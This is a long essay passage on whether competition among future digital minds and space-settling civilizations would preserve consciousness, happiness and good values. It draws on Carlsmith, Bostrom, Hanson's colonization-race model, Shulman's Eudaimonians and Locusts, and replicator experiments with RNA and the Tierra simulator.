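Even if a process was bound to produce us, it might not keep producing things we value. In ForeCast's interview *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*, Carlsmith imagines a small fish that creates a bigger fish, which then eats it. The bigger fish can be glad the process got far enough to produce it and still have excellent reason not to create an even bigger one. He adds that liberal societies have competed with others for only a couple of centuries, which is a short test of whether they would win under much fiercer competition.

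### Art and play as signals

The disequilibrium explains why people can have so much leisure, but not why they like to dance and joke. Our ancestors danced and joked in the Pleistocene, when life was much harder. One explanation is that these activities are costly signals. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a fit bird can carry, so it is good evidence of fitness. Likewise, a person who can spare the effort to write poetry or give a lavish party shows wit, wealth or useful friends. If digital minds also need to prove their qualities to one another, competition might preserve art and play.

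One of Bostrom's three reasons for doubt is that many of the showiest displays in nature serve to attract mates, whereas digital minds could reproduce by copying. This reason has limited force, because people also try to impress allies and rivals. Bostrom himself quotes a passage that describes the Moon landings as a prestige contest between nations.

His second, more damaging reason is that creatures with advanced technology might have less wasteful ways to prove what they are. A bank already trusts a financial statement more than an expensive watch, and a digital mind could let an auditor inspect it directly. The audit would be just as hard to fake as a display and would waste far less. Display might survive for qualities that no auditor can measure, such as the ability to surprise an audience, but competition would give minds a reason to find ways to measure more of them.

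Finally, a costly signal need not be valuable in itself. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth. Gang violence can also be a signal. The theory gives no reason to expect that the signals future minds might send each other would be beautiful rather than dull.

Happiness may have evolved partly as a signal. Bostrom suggests that cheerful people may have seemed healthy, popular and confident about their prospects, so evolution made humans more cheerful than hard work alone required. Digital minds could make themselves happy by adjusting their own moods, but their cheerfulness would then reveal little about how they were doing, which would remove one of the reasons for them to be happy.

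### Whether competition would keep consciousness

Selection acts on what minds do and the resources they use. It would remove consciousness only if a mind without it could do the same work with fewer resources, or better work with the same resources. Whether such a mind is possible depends on what consciousness is, which researchers disagree about.

Carlsmith thinks it possible that any sufficiently sophisticated mind is conscious if it can model itself and the world and reflect on its own states. Even a civilization of power maximizers would then contain a great deal of consciousness, because the winners would need intelligence to build excellent spaceships and cope with surprises. Bostrom's "Disneyland without children" would have conscious inhabitants, though not necessarily happy ones. There might also be few of them, because an economy of modules needs self-knowledge somewhere but not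 in, say, a module that does arithmetic. Competition could confine consciousness to the places where a model of the self is useful.

In his interview with ForeCast, Carlsmith says that the winners of the competition would have godlike understanding but "might not be conscious", which he treats as an open question. He compares competition to a company that gives its staff only as much holiday as keeps them productive, then stops giving any once it can build workers that don't need it. Competition might likewise eliminate consciousness once minds can be productive without it.

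Consciousness might also be useful without being necessary. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) reports that some people expect conscious AI to function better, though it describes the benefits of building such systems as speculative. If they are right, competition would favour consciousness at first. But that advantage would last only until somebody found another way to perform the same function, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. A civilization that redesigned its minds for millions of years would have plenty of time to look for one.

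Others hold that consciousness requires biology. In that case no society of emulations or AI systems would be conscious, however little its members competed, and the handover itself would remove consciousness from civilization. Carlsmith finds the arguments for this view very weak. He imagines a person whose brain turns out to be a computer made of gold, and asks whether a silver computer running the same algorithm would be conscious too. If the gold were replaced with silver bit by bit, the person would notice no change. The introspection that led the gold mind to conclude that it was conscious would also run in the silver one, and none of its steps would depend on the material being gold.

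He admits that real brains may not be computers in this sense. Living cells depend on particular molecules, and it may be physically impossible to replace each one without changing how the brain works. Critics also suspect that simulating a mind doesn't produce consciousness, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to minds that run the same algorithm, and competition changes the algorithm. A faithful copy of a conscious mind could be conscious while its thousandth redesign was not, and the redesign might still describe a rich inner life if customers preferred that.

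Some philosophers deny that a being has to be conscious to benefit from anything. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers an agent that has beliefs and desires but cannot represent its own mental states, which one family of theories says is necessary for consciousness. It asks why such an agent should have no welfare if getting what it wants is good for it. The paper also examines the fallback position that a being needs only the capacity for consciousness. Awkwardly, this implies that a being that never used that capacity could have welfare throughout a life without a single experience.

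*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, asked how likely it was that a computer could have welfare without any capacity for experience. It lists possible grounds for such welfare, including desires, knowledge, the ability to reflect on one's own reasons, and states that resemble experiences in structure or function. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) describes a thought experiment about the last of these by Geoffrey Lee, who imagines unconscious aliens whose inner states have the same functions as ours. Lee argues that those states would matter as much as our own.

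If any of these views is right, an unconscious successor civilization could have beneficiaries. On the theory that welfare consists in satisfied desires, power maximizers that win in a competitive world would be doing extremely well, because they want growth and get it. Some readers will take this as a reason to worry less about power maximizers, and others as a reason to doubt the theory.

Carlsmith doubts that intelligence alone would lead the winning minds to recognise that joy and consciousness are worth keeping, and to keep them, even if there are moral truths for them to discover. Knowing mathematics helps an agent gain power, so selection favours getting it right. But if mistakes in some branch of mathematics made an agent more powerful, strong enough selection would produce brilliant minds that got that branch wrong, or that knew the truth and didn't act on it. The same would happen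 with moral knowledge wherever acting on it made an agent less competitive.

Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure than about consciousness, and he doubts that efficient machines would be beautiful, since most missiles and factories aren't. He grants that competition may reward cooperation, as the researcher Beren Millidge has argued, but kindness to those too weak to return it looks less secure. A successor civilization could therefore remain conscious and still lose most of what makes consciousness worth having.

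### Two ways to be outcompeted

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep consciousness and activities worth having for their own sake. He says that more efficient rivals could take their resources and drive them to extinction, as usually happens to less efficient species. Alternatively, they could survive indefinitely, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth shrank towards zero.

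Eudaemonic agents might survive even a war over resources. Unlike plants and animals, advanced agents could sign treaties and form alliances, and they might find ways to make permanent commitments and prove them. Some eudaemonic agents could negotiate a place in the winning coalition. Bostrom is more doubtful that they could keep their property in the long run without coordinated control over how selection works, because more productive rivals could rob them or gradually win laws in their own favour.

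He counts the second outcome as a disaster too, because of the lost opportunity. If eudaemonic agents own 1,000 units of resources and their rivals take another 999,000 unclaimed units, the eudaemonic agents keep everything they had but miss the chance to fill a thousand times as much of the world with lives worth living. How bad this is depends partly on population ethics. Someone who thinks that we do no wrong by failing to create happy people will see a much smaller loss than someone who wants as many good lives as possible.

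Bostrom notes, however, that a falling share is not always a loss. If unconscious robots raise a society's resources from 1,000 units to 10,000, and the eudaemonic agents' share drops from everything to a fifth, those agents have 2,000 units, twice what they had before. The robots do harm only if they take resources that eudaemonic agents would otherwise have had. Secure property rights could protect what people already own, but they do not yet cover unreached stars and galaxies, which more efficient agents might reach first.

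## A race to settle space

Most of the resources that a successor civilization could use lie in star systems that nobody owns. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) analyzes how a race for those resources would change the competitors. Hanson was writing for people who search for alien civilizations, and he thought that astronomers relied too much on intuition about how aliens would behave. Some assumed that life fills every niche. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that aggressive societies destroy themselves, so only peaceful ones would last long enough to settle the galaxy. Hanson wanted predictions that would hold across a wide range of starting values, so he based them on selection.

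### Seeds and oases

Settlers in the model live at "oases", such as stars, with nearly empty space between them. A colony begins when a seed, a craft able to build an economy from local materials, lands at an oasis. The colony grows and then launches seeds of its own. Its members choose how long to grow before launching, how far to send the seeds, and how fast and tough to make them. A colony that waits longer can launch more seeds but loses time. Faster or tougher seeds take more resources to build, so the colony can launch fewer of them.

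Let *R*(*s*) be the resources available for seeds after a colony has grown for a time *s*, and let *C* be the cost of one seed. Let *A*(*x*) be the number of seeds that must set out for one, on average, to survive a journey of length *x*. The colony launches *R*/*C* seeds, and the expected number that survive is

*G* = *R*(*s*) ÷ (*C* × *A*(*x*))

If seeds fly at speed *v*, the time from one landing to the next is *T* = *s* + *x*/*v*, and the lineage advances at an average speed of *x*/*T*.

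Suppose that colonists at the frontier could found two new colonies for each one they have. Some of them could leave a little earlier or fly a little farther, accept more losses, and still keep their numbers up. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until there is no surplus left to trade for speed, so the colonists who end up at the frontier are those who make *x*/*T* as large as possible while keeping *G* at 1 or more. At that maximum, *G* is normally exactly 1, which means that on average only one of a colony's seeds founds a new colony, however many it launches.

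In an invented example, seeds fly at half the speed of light, and one in ten survives each ten light years of travel. The table gives the distance at which one seed is expected to survive.

| Years spent growing | Seeds launched | Distance (light years) | Years in flight | Average speed (light = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 100 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 70 | 1,000 | 30 | 60 | 0.23 |
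| 140 | 10,000 | 40 | 80 | 0.18 |

Colonies that leave after 40 years take over the frontier. By then their growth has begun to slow, since the last tenfold increase took ten years and the next would take thirty. Hanson proves that this holds generally when the risk per light year is constant. He infers that settlers with frontier values would stay in our solar system until economic growth, which has sped up over history, starts to slow.

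A colony in this example might spend a tenth of its resources on music and launch 90 seeds instead of 100. If it sends them the full 20 light years, each generation has nine tenths as many colonies as the one before, and after 50 generations the lineage has half a percent of its original numbers. If each colony instead sends its seeds slightly less far, so that one still survives, the lineage can keep its music but advances about 1 percent more slowly. After 100,000 years, it would be roughly 290 light years behind the frontier.

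Frontier colonists would devote a lot of resources to making their seeds sturdier. If a seed has a one-in-a-trillion chance of surviving its trip, halving the risk per light year raises that chance to one in a million. A million sturdier seeds would then yield as many survivors on average as a trillion plain ones, so a colony would be willing to use up to a million times as many resources on each.

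All this depends on Hanson's assumption that nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so the first seed to land gets it. He thinks property rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds flying at a large fraction of the speed of light. If some authority could allot the stars in advance and enforce the allotment, arriving first would gain a seed nothing, and selection would stop favouring haste.

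### What the race leaves behind

Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Settlers in a hurry would use up whatever supports rapid growth and ignore the rest, which might include most of a star's light and mass. An alien wave could therefore have passed through our region even though a survey of 230 nearby sunlike stars found less than 1 percent of each star's light being intercepted. If one did, we would also expect to find a "wall" of activity at some distance from us, a shortage of the resources that allow fast growth, and perhaps the remains of mines, launchers and failed seeds. Hanson acknowledges that an empty sky needs no explanation if such waves almost never start, so it is weak evidence for his model.

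Hanson mentions that slower waves of colonists with quite different preferences could live on what the first wave didn't want. He left them out of his model, and in his conclusion he called this perhaps its most serious gap.

Ten years later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson used the model to forecast the year one million. He gave at least a 5 percent chance that its assumptions would fit at least 5 percent of our descendants. Life at the frontier would be as hard as for most wild animals. Colonists would spend almost nothing on luxuries and would not care what state they left an oasis in, though Hanson thinks they could still find value and happiness in their lives.

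Most lineages eventually have bad luck and drop back. The 1998 paper describes their choices with a second equation, in which *U* is the value to colonists of landing at a given place and time, and *Q* is the chance that a seed finds its target vacant:

*U*(here, now) = the largest achievable value of *G* × *Q* × *U*(there, later)

Colonists who follow this rule will wait any length of time for returns that keep pace with the wave, but they discount anything that falls behind it. As the good oases fill up, they wait longer before launching and accept worse sites. In the 2008 chapter, they would also give up a middling speed for a chance of going much faster, even if they might go much slower instead. Some might form "threads", long corridors of cooperating colonies that keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same star.

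A few colonists might also stay at an oasis after the main launch and give up on the race. Leaving them a tiny part of the local resources would hardly slow the lineage, so selection works only weakly against this. They could rebuild the oasis and resettle its empty neighbours. Hanson assumes that conquering a developed oasis uses more resources than it gains. If so, these colonists could keep what they had. The character of the whole region would then depend for a long time on which colonists the frontier lineages happened to leave behind.

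Nearly all of the settled universe will eventually be far behind the frontier. If the fastest lineages could keep good values with almost no competitive disadvantage, and act on them only after the frontier had moved past, the race might do those values little harm.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

The researcher Carl Shulman made this argument in 2012 with an imagined contest. Two neighbouring civilizations start expanding at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians like to turn star systems into large numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts are power maximizers that only want to expand as fast as possible, and they produce little or even negative welfare.

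Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could race just as the Locusts do until they reached the most distant galaxies within range, and only then start creating good lives. This argument applies the strategy-stealing assumption to space.

The Eudaimonians' probes must carry instructions for what to do after the race, which the Locusts' probes don't need. Any probe that can cross space and build an industry at the other end needs sophisticated AI, star charts and a vast technical library. Shulman guesses that the instructions might add one part in a billion to all this data. They could be shorter if they only told the probe to obey orders sent later. The engines, shielding and machinery might weigh far more than the memory, so he suggests that the instructions might slow the probe by only a trillionth. Over ten billion light years,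 the Eudaimonians' probes would then fall a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts' probes, which is a delay of less than four days at close to the speed of light.

Extra mass slows a very fast probe less than one might expect. With the same launch energy, a probe launched at 87 percent of the speed of light loses about a sixth of a percent of its speed for each percent of mass added.

A handicap of one trillionth is too small to matter because the space the Eudaimonians and Locusts can reach is limited. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away from us, and those beyond some billions of light years are already out of reach. If they could reach unlimited space, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light years behind after a trillion trillion light years, and the Locusts would have surrounded them long before then.

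Suppose the two civilizations start ten light years apart, launch at the same moment, fly at steady speeds and keep whatever they reach first. If we ignore cosmic expansion, the slower side ends up with a ball of space with a radius of about ten light years divided by twice the fraction by which it is slower.

| Speed handicap | Radius of the slower side's territory |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 500 light years |
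| one millionth | 5 million light years |
| one billionth | 5 billion light years |
| one trillionth | 5 trillion light years |

The reachable universe has a radius of roughly 15 billion light years. With a handicap of a trillionth, the two sides would split it almost evenly. With a handicap of a billionth, the Eudaimonians would get about 3 percent, and with a millionth they would keep only their own cosmic neighbourhood. Luck would make these results less extreme, because a billionth is a lag of only ten light years after ten billion, and ordinary delays could easily be larger. Still, Shulman's conclusion holds only if the true handicap from carrying values is extremely small, and his estimate covers only the handicap from storing them.

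### What the Eudaimonians need

Hanson replied to Shulman that people who controlled much of the early frontier could indeed control much of what was left unburned, if they competed as hard as everyone else and waited until an oasis had fallen too far behind to help in the race. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. This seems right about the probes, but the people who launch them still have to choose to program them that way.

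The builders of space probes might not bother to include plans for other people's happiness. One of Shulman's readers pointed out that such plans give the builders nothing, and that a simple replicator is easier to make. Shulman replied that launching the first probes would take a huge mobilization of resources, and that nobody would rally around creating simple replicators, or "Locusts."

The same reader worried that the race itself could cause suffering. If probes can feel, each one that runs out of energy might experience something like starvation, and most probes fail. Shulman answered that propulsion, fuel and shielding leave a probe little room for computation, so even very unhappy control programs would count for little beside the lives that settled systems could later support. His answer assumes that those lives come about, which they would not if the race ended with the Eudaimonians'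 instructions lost or ignored.

Probes must also keep their goals through many generations. Error correction should make accidental changes rare. A probe that lost its instructions would gain only a trillionth in speed, too little to give its descendants a noticeable advantage. But a mutation that made a lineage more reckless could spread much faster. If technology is still improving, the goals must also survive repeated redesigns. Hanson's forecast avoids this difficulty by assuming that a million years of research have left almost nothing to improve.

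The number of generations is disputed. Hanson (2008) assumed that no seed could reliably cross a million light years in one trip, so settlers would have to stop often and selection would act over many generations. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considers much longer journeys, using Stuart Armstrong's calculations for probes that leave at half the speed of light and gradually lose speed as the universe expands. A single launch reaches about 4 billion light years. Stopping every billion years to speed up again extends this to 7.5 billion, and stopping constantly would add almost nothing more. On these figures, a lineage might go through about ten generations while spreading between galaxies. By the share formula, a value that puts its holders at a 1 percent disadvantage per generation would lose little of its share in ten generations but would nearly vanish in a thousand.

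Another weakness of the plan is that the Eudaimonians hope to use the same resources that they could burn for speed. Shulman imagines Locusts taking whole solar systems apart to build rockets with a minuscule chance of catching up with the frontier. Early in the race, he says, the Eudaimonians would also do such things wherever they gave a noticeable boost, because burning one system might win them many others. They would cut back as the universe filled up and would have no reason to burn the last systems they reached, while the Locusts would have no reason to stop. How much the Eudaimonians lose by stopping first depends on how much territory can be gained by burning a system.

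### The price of speed

Recent papers give different impressions of how demanding the energy needs of interstellar travel are. *Pulsars as natural launchers of interstellar probes* (2026) calls the energy needed to launch a fast probe a substantial burden even for an advanced civilization, and suggests using the rotation of dead stars instead. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) calls the energy negligible, but it considers slower craft. Its probe carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy at 1 percent of the speed of light, which implies a mass of ten kilograms. At 99.5 percent, the same mass would carry about 180,000 times as much energy. That is still no more than a quarter of an hour's output for the civilization the paper describes, which has at least 10¹⁶ watts available. Carrying fuel to slow down at the far end would multiply the energy needed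 by about twenty, even with a perfect engine.

A settler with no rivals would still have good reason to send fast probes, because they can reach galaxies that slower ones never will. Armstrong and Sandberg concluded in *Eternity in six hours* that even launching probes towards the whole reachable universe would be relatively simple for a civilization that already spanned many stars. A summary of their argument on the forum LessWrong, *What are the claims arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours*, gives 116 million reachable galaxies at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80 percent and 4.13 billion at 99 percent.

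In a race, the last fraction of a percent matters too. Sandberg imagines a civilization that turns a fraction *f* of its mass into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them. As a fraction of the speed of light, their speed is

*v* = √(1 − *f*²)

If half the mass goes into probes, they fly at 87 percent of the speed of light. With a tenth of the mass in probes, they reach 99.5 percent, and with a hundredth, 99.995 percent. Going from a tenth to a hundredth means sending a tenth as many probes to gain half a percent in speed. But only the order of arrival matters in a race, and over a billion light years the faster probes would arrive five million years earlier.

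In Sandberg's analysis, the richer of two groups wins if they know each other's plans. It sends similar probes to the same places and uses its extra resources to make them faster. The poorer group can concentrate on a few targets, but if the richer group expects this, it can do the same. A later, faster launch can overcome a head start. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with most of a solar system's resources sets off at once for a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. Its poorer rival first harvests nearby stars, then uses the pooled resources for a faster launch and arrives after a total of 214 years. The first group could have done this too, and Sandberg calls its choice a major strategic mistake.

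Probes have a speed limit below the speed of light. Dust grains hit a fast probe with explosive force, and the thin gas between the stars acts on it like a beam of radiation, so anything built from ordinary matter will eventually break. Once both sides are flying as fast as their probes can withstand, more energy doesn't help. Reaching that limit takes little energy compared with what there is to win. Sandberg calculates that the mass of one solar system could send 540 billion tonnes of probes to each of the roughly million billion stars in a supercluster, at 96 percent of the speed of light. Giving each probe a thousand times as much energy would require first harvesting a region about ten times as wide.

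He concludes that a race for speed would use only a very small share of the resources within reach, which is evidence against the wildfire scenario. But he allows for two exceptions. Settlers may need enormous numbers of probes if the journey is so dangerous that almost none survive. And rivals stuck at the same top speed may keep launching probes because each has some chance of arriving first, which could consume any amount of resources.

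The same disagreement came up in 2026 in a forum discussion started by Wei Dai, who had commented on a draft of Hanson's paper in the 1990s. One participant thought a civilization could get close to the maximum speed with a very small fraction of its resources, so burning more would not win more territory. Dai responded with an AI-written argument that the energy needed grows without limit near the speed of light, so racers would have to convert almost everything they owned into propulsion. Someone else objected that once a probe reaches 0.999 of the speed of light, adding more nines hardly matters. Dai accepted this and turned to the other way rivals could waste resources, which is to send more colony ships and warships instead of faster ones.

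Dai's model of that contest has two players who each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns some of what it owns, and they divide the new galaxy in proportion to the amounts burned. If both want as much as possible at the end, each burns a quarter of a galaxy, which is half of what it owns. They split the new galaxy evenly and finish with three quarters of a galaxy each. Each would have finished with a whole galaxy if they had agreed to share the new one evenly without burning anything.

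The larger the prize, the smaller the share of the total that is lost. If the players were competing for a thousand galaxies, each would burn its entire half of the galaxy they share, but together they would destroy only a thousandth of the total. Waste would reach the scale Hanson describes only if the winners burned their new galaxies in each later contest. This can't continue to the edge of the reachable universe. Half the volume of a sphere lies in the outer fifth of its radius, so a large part of the territory will be won when there is little left beyond it to fight over.

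Another participant, who had once thought Hanson was probably right, now put the chance that an uncoordinated race would squander most of a galaxy at around 30 percent. This person also noticed that Hanson never estimated how much would be lost. His equations are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth, for example if settlers used most of the starlight emitted during the race and then moved on. The paper's suggestive title may have led many people to think he had shown more.

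### A rival that wants the race

Both players in Dai's model would gladly sign a treaty. Carlsmith's 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, distinguishes negative-sum competition from a real disadvantage for good values. In it, he imagines settlers who burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. Someone who wants to fill galaxies with paperclips would hate this as much as someone who wants to fill them with happy people, so the two could agree to stop. A power maximizer would refuse, because it wants to burn through galaxies as fast as possible.

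In Dai's model, a power maximizer cares nothing for what it keeps, so it burns its whole half galaxy to compete for a new one. The other player's best response is to burn about 0.21 of a galaxy, which wins it 29 percent of the new one and leaves it with 0.59 in all, compared with 0.75 against an ordinary opponent. If it copied the power maximizer and burned everything, it would finish with only 0.5. Strategy-stealing fails here because the strategy destroys the resources that the other player wants to keep. With a thousand galaxies at stake, the difference disappears because both players burn all they have and split the prize evenly. Power maximizers therefore have their advantage late in the race, when there is little left to win compared with what each side already holds.

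Carlsmith says that how bad this would be depends on the physics of space colonization, in which he claims no expertise. He also worries that power maximizers could emerge from civilizations that started out with other values. Agents that first want resources as a means and then come to want them for their own sake may compete slightly better, and selection would then push each generation a little further in that direction. During the talk, he came to regret calling such agents "locusts" because the word makes them sound like pests, and he suggested "power maximizers" instead.

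If bargaining can't stop such an agent, somebody has to prevent it from setting out or overtake it soon afterwards. Hanson (2008) thinks this is possible only while the region around Earth is growing and innovating quickly, because richer and better-equipped expeditions can then catch up with settlers who break the rules. Once that growth slows, neither threats nor rewards can reach the frontier. Sandberg is much less worried about the downsides of speed, but he also expects enforcement to fail as distances grow. He warns that poor initial rules could lead to enormous waste, because resources may be worth up to 10³⁰ times more to a civilization that saves them for the very distant future.

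## Experiments with evolving molecules and programs

Hanson's settlers exist only in equations, but biologists and programmers have run real contests between much simpler replicators, which are things that multiply by copying and pass their features on to the copies. Of two famous contests, one used strands of RNA and the other used short computer programs. These replicators had no values, but they did have working parts, and competition removed many of these once they no longer gave a net advantage in replicating.

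### RNA in a test tube

In the 1960s, the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues at the University of Illinois studied Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. Its genes form a single strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, about 3,600 units (nucleotides) long. They carry instructions for the virus's coat and for part of the enzyme that copies the RNA. Spiegelman's group purified this enzyme and found that it could copy the virus's RNA in a test tube without any cells.

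Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, asked what would happen if the only demand on the RNA was "the Biblical injunction, multiply", as fast as possible. They mixed a trace of viral RNA with the enzyme and a supply of nucleotides, waited 20 minutes, and moved 8 percent of the liquid to a fresh tube of enzyme and nucleotides. They made 74 transfers in this way. A type of strand had to multiply more than twelvefold in each tube to keep its numbers from falling. The team shortened the wait in stages, from 20 minutes to 5, to keep favouring the strands that the enzyme finished copying first.

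After the fourth transfer, the tubes stopped producing RNA that could infect bacteria. By the 74th, the RNA had lost 83 percent of its length. The enzyme now added nucleotides 2.6 times as fast, and each strand needed only about a sixth as many, so the short RNA multiplied 15 times as fast as the original. Samples the team froze along the way showed that the RNA shrank in several steps.

The virus's genes were a useless burden in the tube because the experimenters supplied the enzyme and there were no bacteria to infect. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final RNA had lost all three of its original genes but kept the stretch that the enzyme recognises. In *Sol Spiegelman's quantitative evolution experiments*, a 1997 interview, the chemist Manfred Eigen explained that the enzyme would have recognised an even shorter strand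 less efficiently.

*Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules* (Levisohn and Spiegelman, 1969) reported that the 1967 RNA strand had about 550 nucleotides, not the 218 that popular accounts often give. Eigen describes a strand of 216 nucleotides as the starting point of a separate experiment, and later work with different enzymes produced strands as short as about 50 nucleotides.

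Selection didn't always shorten the RNA. Levisohn and Spiegelman took strands that were already short and cut the supply of one nucleotide to a hundredth of the usual amount. After dozens of transfers, they had a strand that doubled in 1.16 minutes under these conditions, compared with 1.81 minutes for an earlier variant of about the same length. In another series, they added a drug that interferes with copying. With the drug present, the resulting strand doubled in half the time its predecessor took, but it was no faster without the drug.

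The virus's genes disappeared quickly because they made up most of the strand, and longer strands take longer to copy. A digital mind's values might be a much smaller burden, like the instructions in Shulman's space probes, unless the mind acted on those values while it was competing.

### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray described a similar contest between programs in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). He built a simulated computer called Tierra, with memory for 60,000 instructions, and put in one program he had written by hand. This ancestor was 80 instructions long and did nothing but copy itself. It found the markers at its beginning and end, calculated its length from their positions, reserved a block of memory that size, and filled the block one instruction at a time. The copy then ran too.

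Programs took turns using the processor. Once they filled about 80 percent of the memory, a routine called the reaper began deleting them, starting mostly with the oldest and those that made the most errors.

Tierra also mutated programs by flipping random bits, one in memory for about every 10,000 instructions that ran and one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that a program copied. Flipping a bit changes an instruction without deleting anything. Deletions happened when a mutation made a program measure its own length wrongly. In the ancestor, one flipped bit in instruction 42 could turn the marker for the copying routine into a marker for the program's end. The program would then measure its length as 45 instructions and copy only those, so its offspring would have no copying routine.

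Such an offspring could still multiply, because Ray let programs read and run each other's code, though not overwrite it. The 45-instruction program searched nearby memory for a neighbour's copying routine and used it. Ray called this program a parasite. It did not harm its host directly, but it competed with the host for space and had less code to copy. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

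Some programs of 79 instructions were immune to this parasite. Ray then found a parasite of 51 instructions that could live off one of them, although 14 other variants of the same length could not.

Other hosts, called "hyper-parasites", were immune to parasites and also exploited them. They too were 80 instructions long, and one that Ray examined differed from the ancestor in 19 of them. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine never returned control to the parasite. It loaded the hyper-parasite's location and length into the parasite's processor, which from then on made copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites extinct.

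The survivors were close relatives, and some of their descendants began to depend on each other. Programs of 61 instructions could copy themselves only next to others of their kind, because each needed a neighbour to catch a jump in the code and pass it back. This dependence allowed them to be 24 percent shorter than the ancestor. Then cheats of 27 instructions appeared, which sat between two cooperating programs and took control of execution as it passed between them.

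Ray had planned none of these relationships, so Tierra is good evidence that competition can create as well as discard. It also discarded a lot, and in 1992 the University of Delaware Messenger reported that the smallest program to arise had 22 instructions and could reproduce almost six times faster than the ancestor. New ways of life also don't satisfy the stability requirement, and most of those that arose in Tierra were ways to exploit a neighbour or avoid being exploited.

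### Why the faster copier doesn't always take over

In many runs, parasites coexisted with their hosts even though the parasites could copy themselves faster. This coexistence needs explaining because a constant advantage normally leaves only one surviving type, as *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* (2026) notes for types that grow exponentially on a shared resource.

The parasites' advantage shrank as they became common. A parasite could usually search only 200 to 400 instructions away for a copying routine, so most no longer had a host within range. Those parasites failed to copy themselves, made errors and moved up the reaper's list. The hosts then recovered, which helped the next generation of parasites.

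The share formula shows the effect if the advantage is allowed to vary. Suppose that the parasites' advantage per period is 30 percent minus their own share of the population:

| Parasites' share now | Parasites' advantage | Share one period later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | +29 percent | 1.3 percent |
| 10 percent | +20 percent | 11.8 percent |
| 30 percent | none | 30 percent |
| 60 percent | −30 percent | 51.2 percent |
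| 90 percent | −60 percent | 78.3 percent |

Parasites become more common below 30 percent and less common above it, so neither population disappears. In Tierra the two populations rose and fell in cycles, probably because each took time to respond to the other.

Parasites could protect variety among their hosts. Ray switched off mutation and let programs of 20 different lengths compete over a run of 30 million instructions, and only the eight shortest lengths survived. When he repeated the contest with the 45-instruction parasite, 15 of the 20 survived alongside it.

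Rivals can also coexist without parasites. Some strands of RNA or DNA stick to their partners after copying, and a paired strand can't serve as a template. The more common a type is, the more often this happens. In the standard model, a type's growth is proportional to the square root of its numbers, so a type a hundred times rarer grows ten times faster per strand. If one type copies twice as fast as another, the slower type still settles at a fifth of the population.

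More recent RNA experiments have also found coexistence. In *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network* (2022), one type of RNA diversified into a network of five hosts and parasites, four of which could keep replicating together. One host came to copy all five types. *Plausible pathway for a host-parasite molecular replication network to increase its complexity* (Kamiura, Mizuuchi and Ichihashi, 2022) examines how such networks might grow, with each new parasite followed by a host that resists it.

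But parasites can also destroy the whole system. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* (2020) says that parasites inevitably appear when replicators lose a function. Dividing the mixture into small compartments helps, because parasites in one compartment can't use up the hosts in another. In the experiments without compartments in *Darwinian Evolution of Self-Replicating DNA in a Synthetic Protocell* (2024), parasites probably drove the DNA replicators extinct.

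If a value hurts its holders in competition except when it is rare, it could survive but be held by very few minds. For instance, honest minds might earn high fees in a society of liars because customers would have few of them to choose from. If honesty's advantage were 2 percent minus the share of honest minds, a civilization that started out 99 percent honest would end up about 2 percent honest.

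### Whether complexity grows or shrinks

In Tierra, program length depended heavily on how Ray shared out processor time. Equal slices favoured small programs, because they had less to copy. When he made the slices proportional to length, so that size gave no automatic advantage, lengths stayed in the 80s for a long time and then jumped to between 400 and 800 instructions within a million or two executed instructions. When he favoured large programs, one run produced some that were more than 23,000 instructions long.

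Longer programs were also harder to copy accurately. At Ray's mutation rates, an 80-instruction program would pick up a copying error about once every 12 to 31 copies, while a 1,000-instruction program would average 0.4 to 1 errors per copy. Two communities died out after programs of 700 to 1,400 instructions took over, and Ray suspected that the programs' code had "melted".

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started without an ancestor program. They filled 32 areas with about half a million random programs, each 32 bytes long, and gave each area its own mathematical task. A program that solved its task got more chances to run alongside another program. During these runs, it could overwrite the other program with a copy of itself if it had the code to do so.

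The first successful copiers used all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, they displaced the programs that could solve tasks, and the number of solved tasks fell. Later, a new kind of copier that needed only a few bytes took over. This left room for other code, and the number of solved tasks recovered and kept growing. These compact copiers also tolerated mutations better, so they took over even when solving tasks brought no reward, though more slowly.

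A lost function can therefore return if the environment still rewards it. The programs later solved harder tasks, mostly because areas occasionally exchanged programs and solutions to easy tasks became the starting point for difficult ones. Programs in completely isolated areas solved only the simplest equations. This is encouraging for abilities, but less so for a value like kindness to the weak, which might bring no reward that could restore it.

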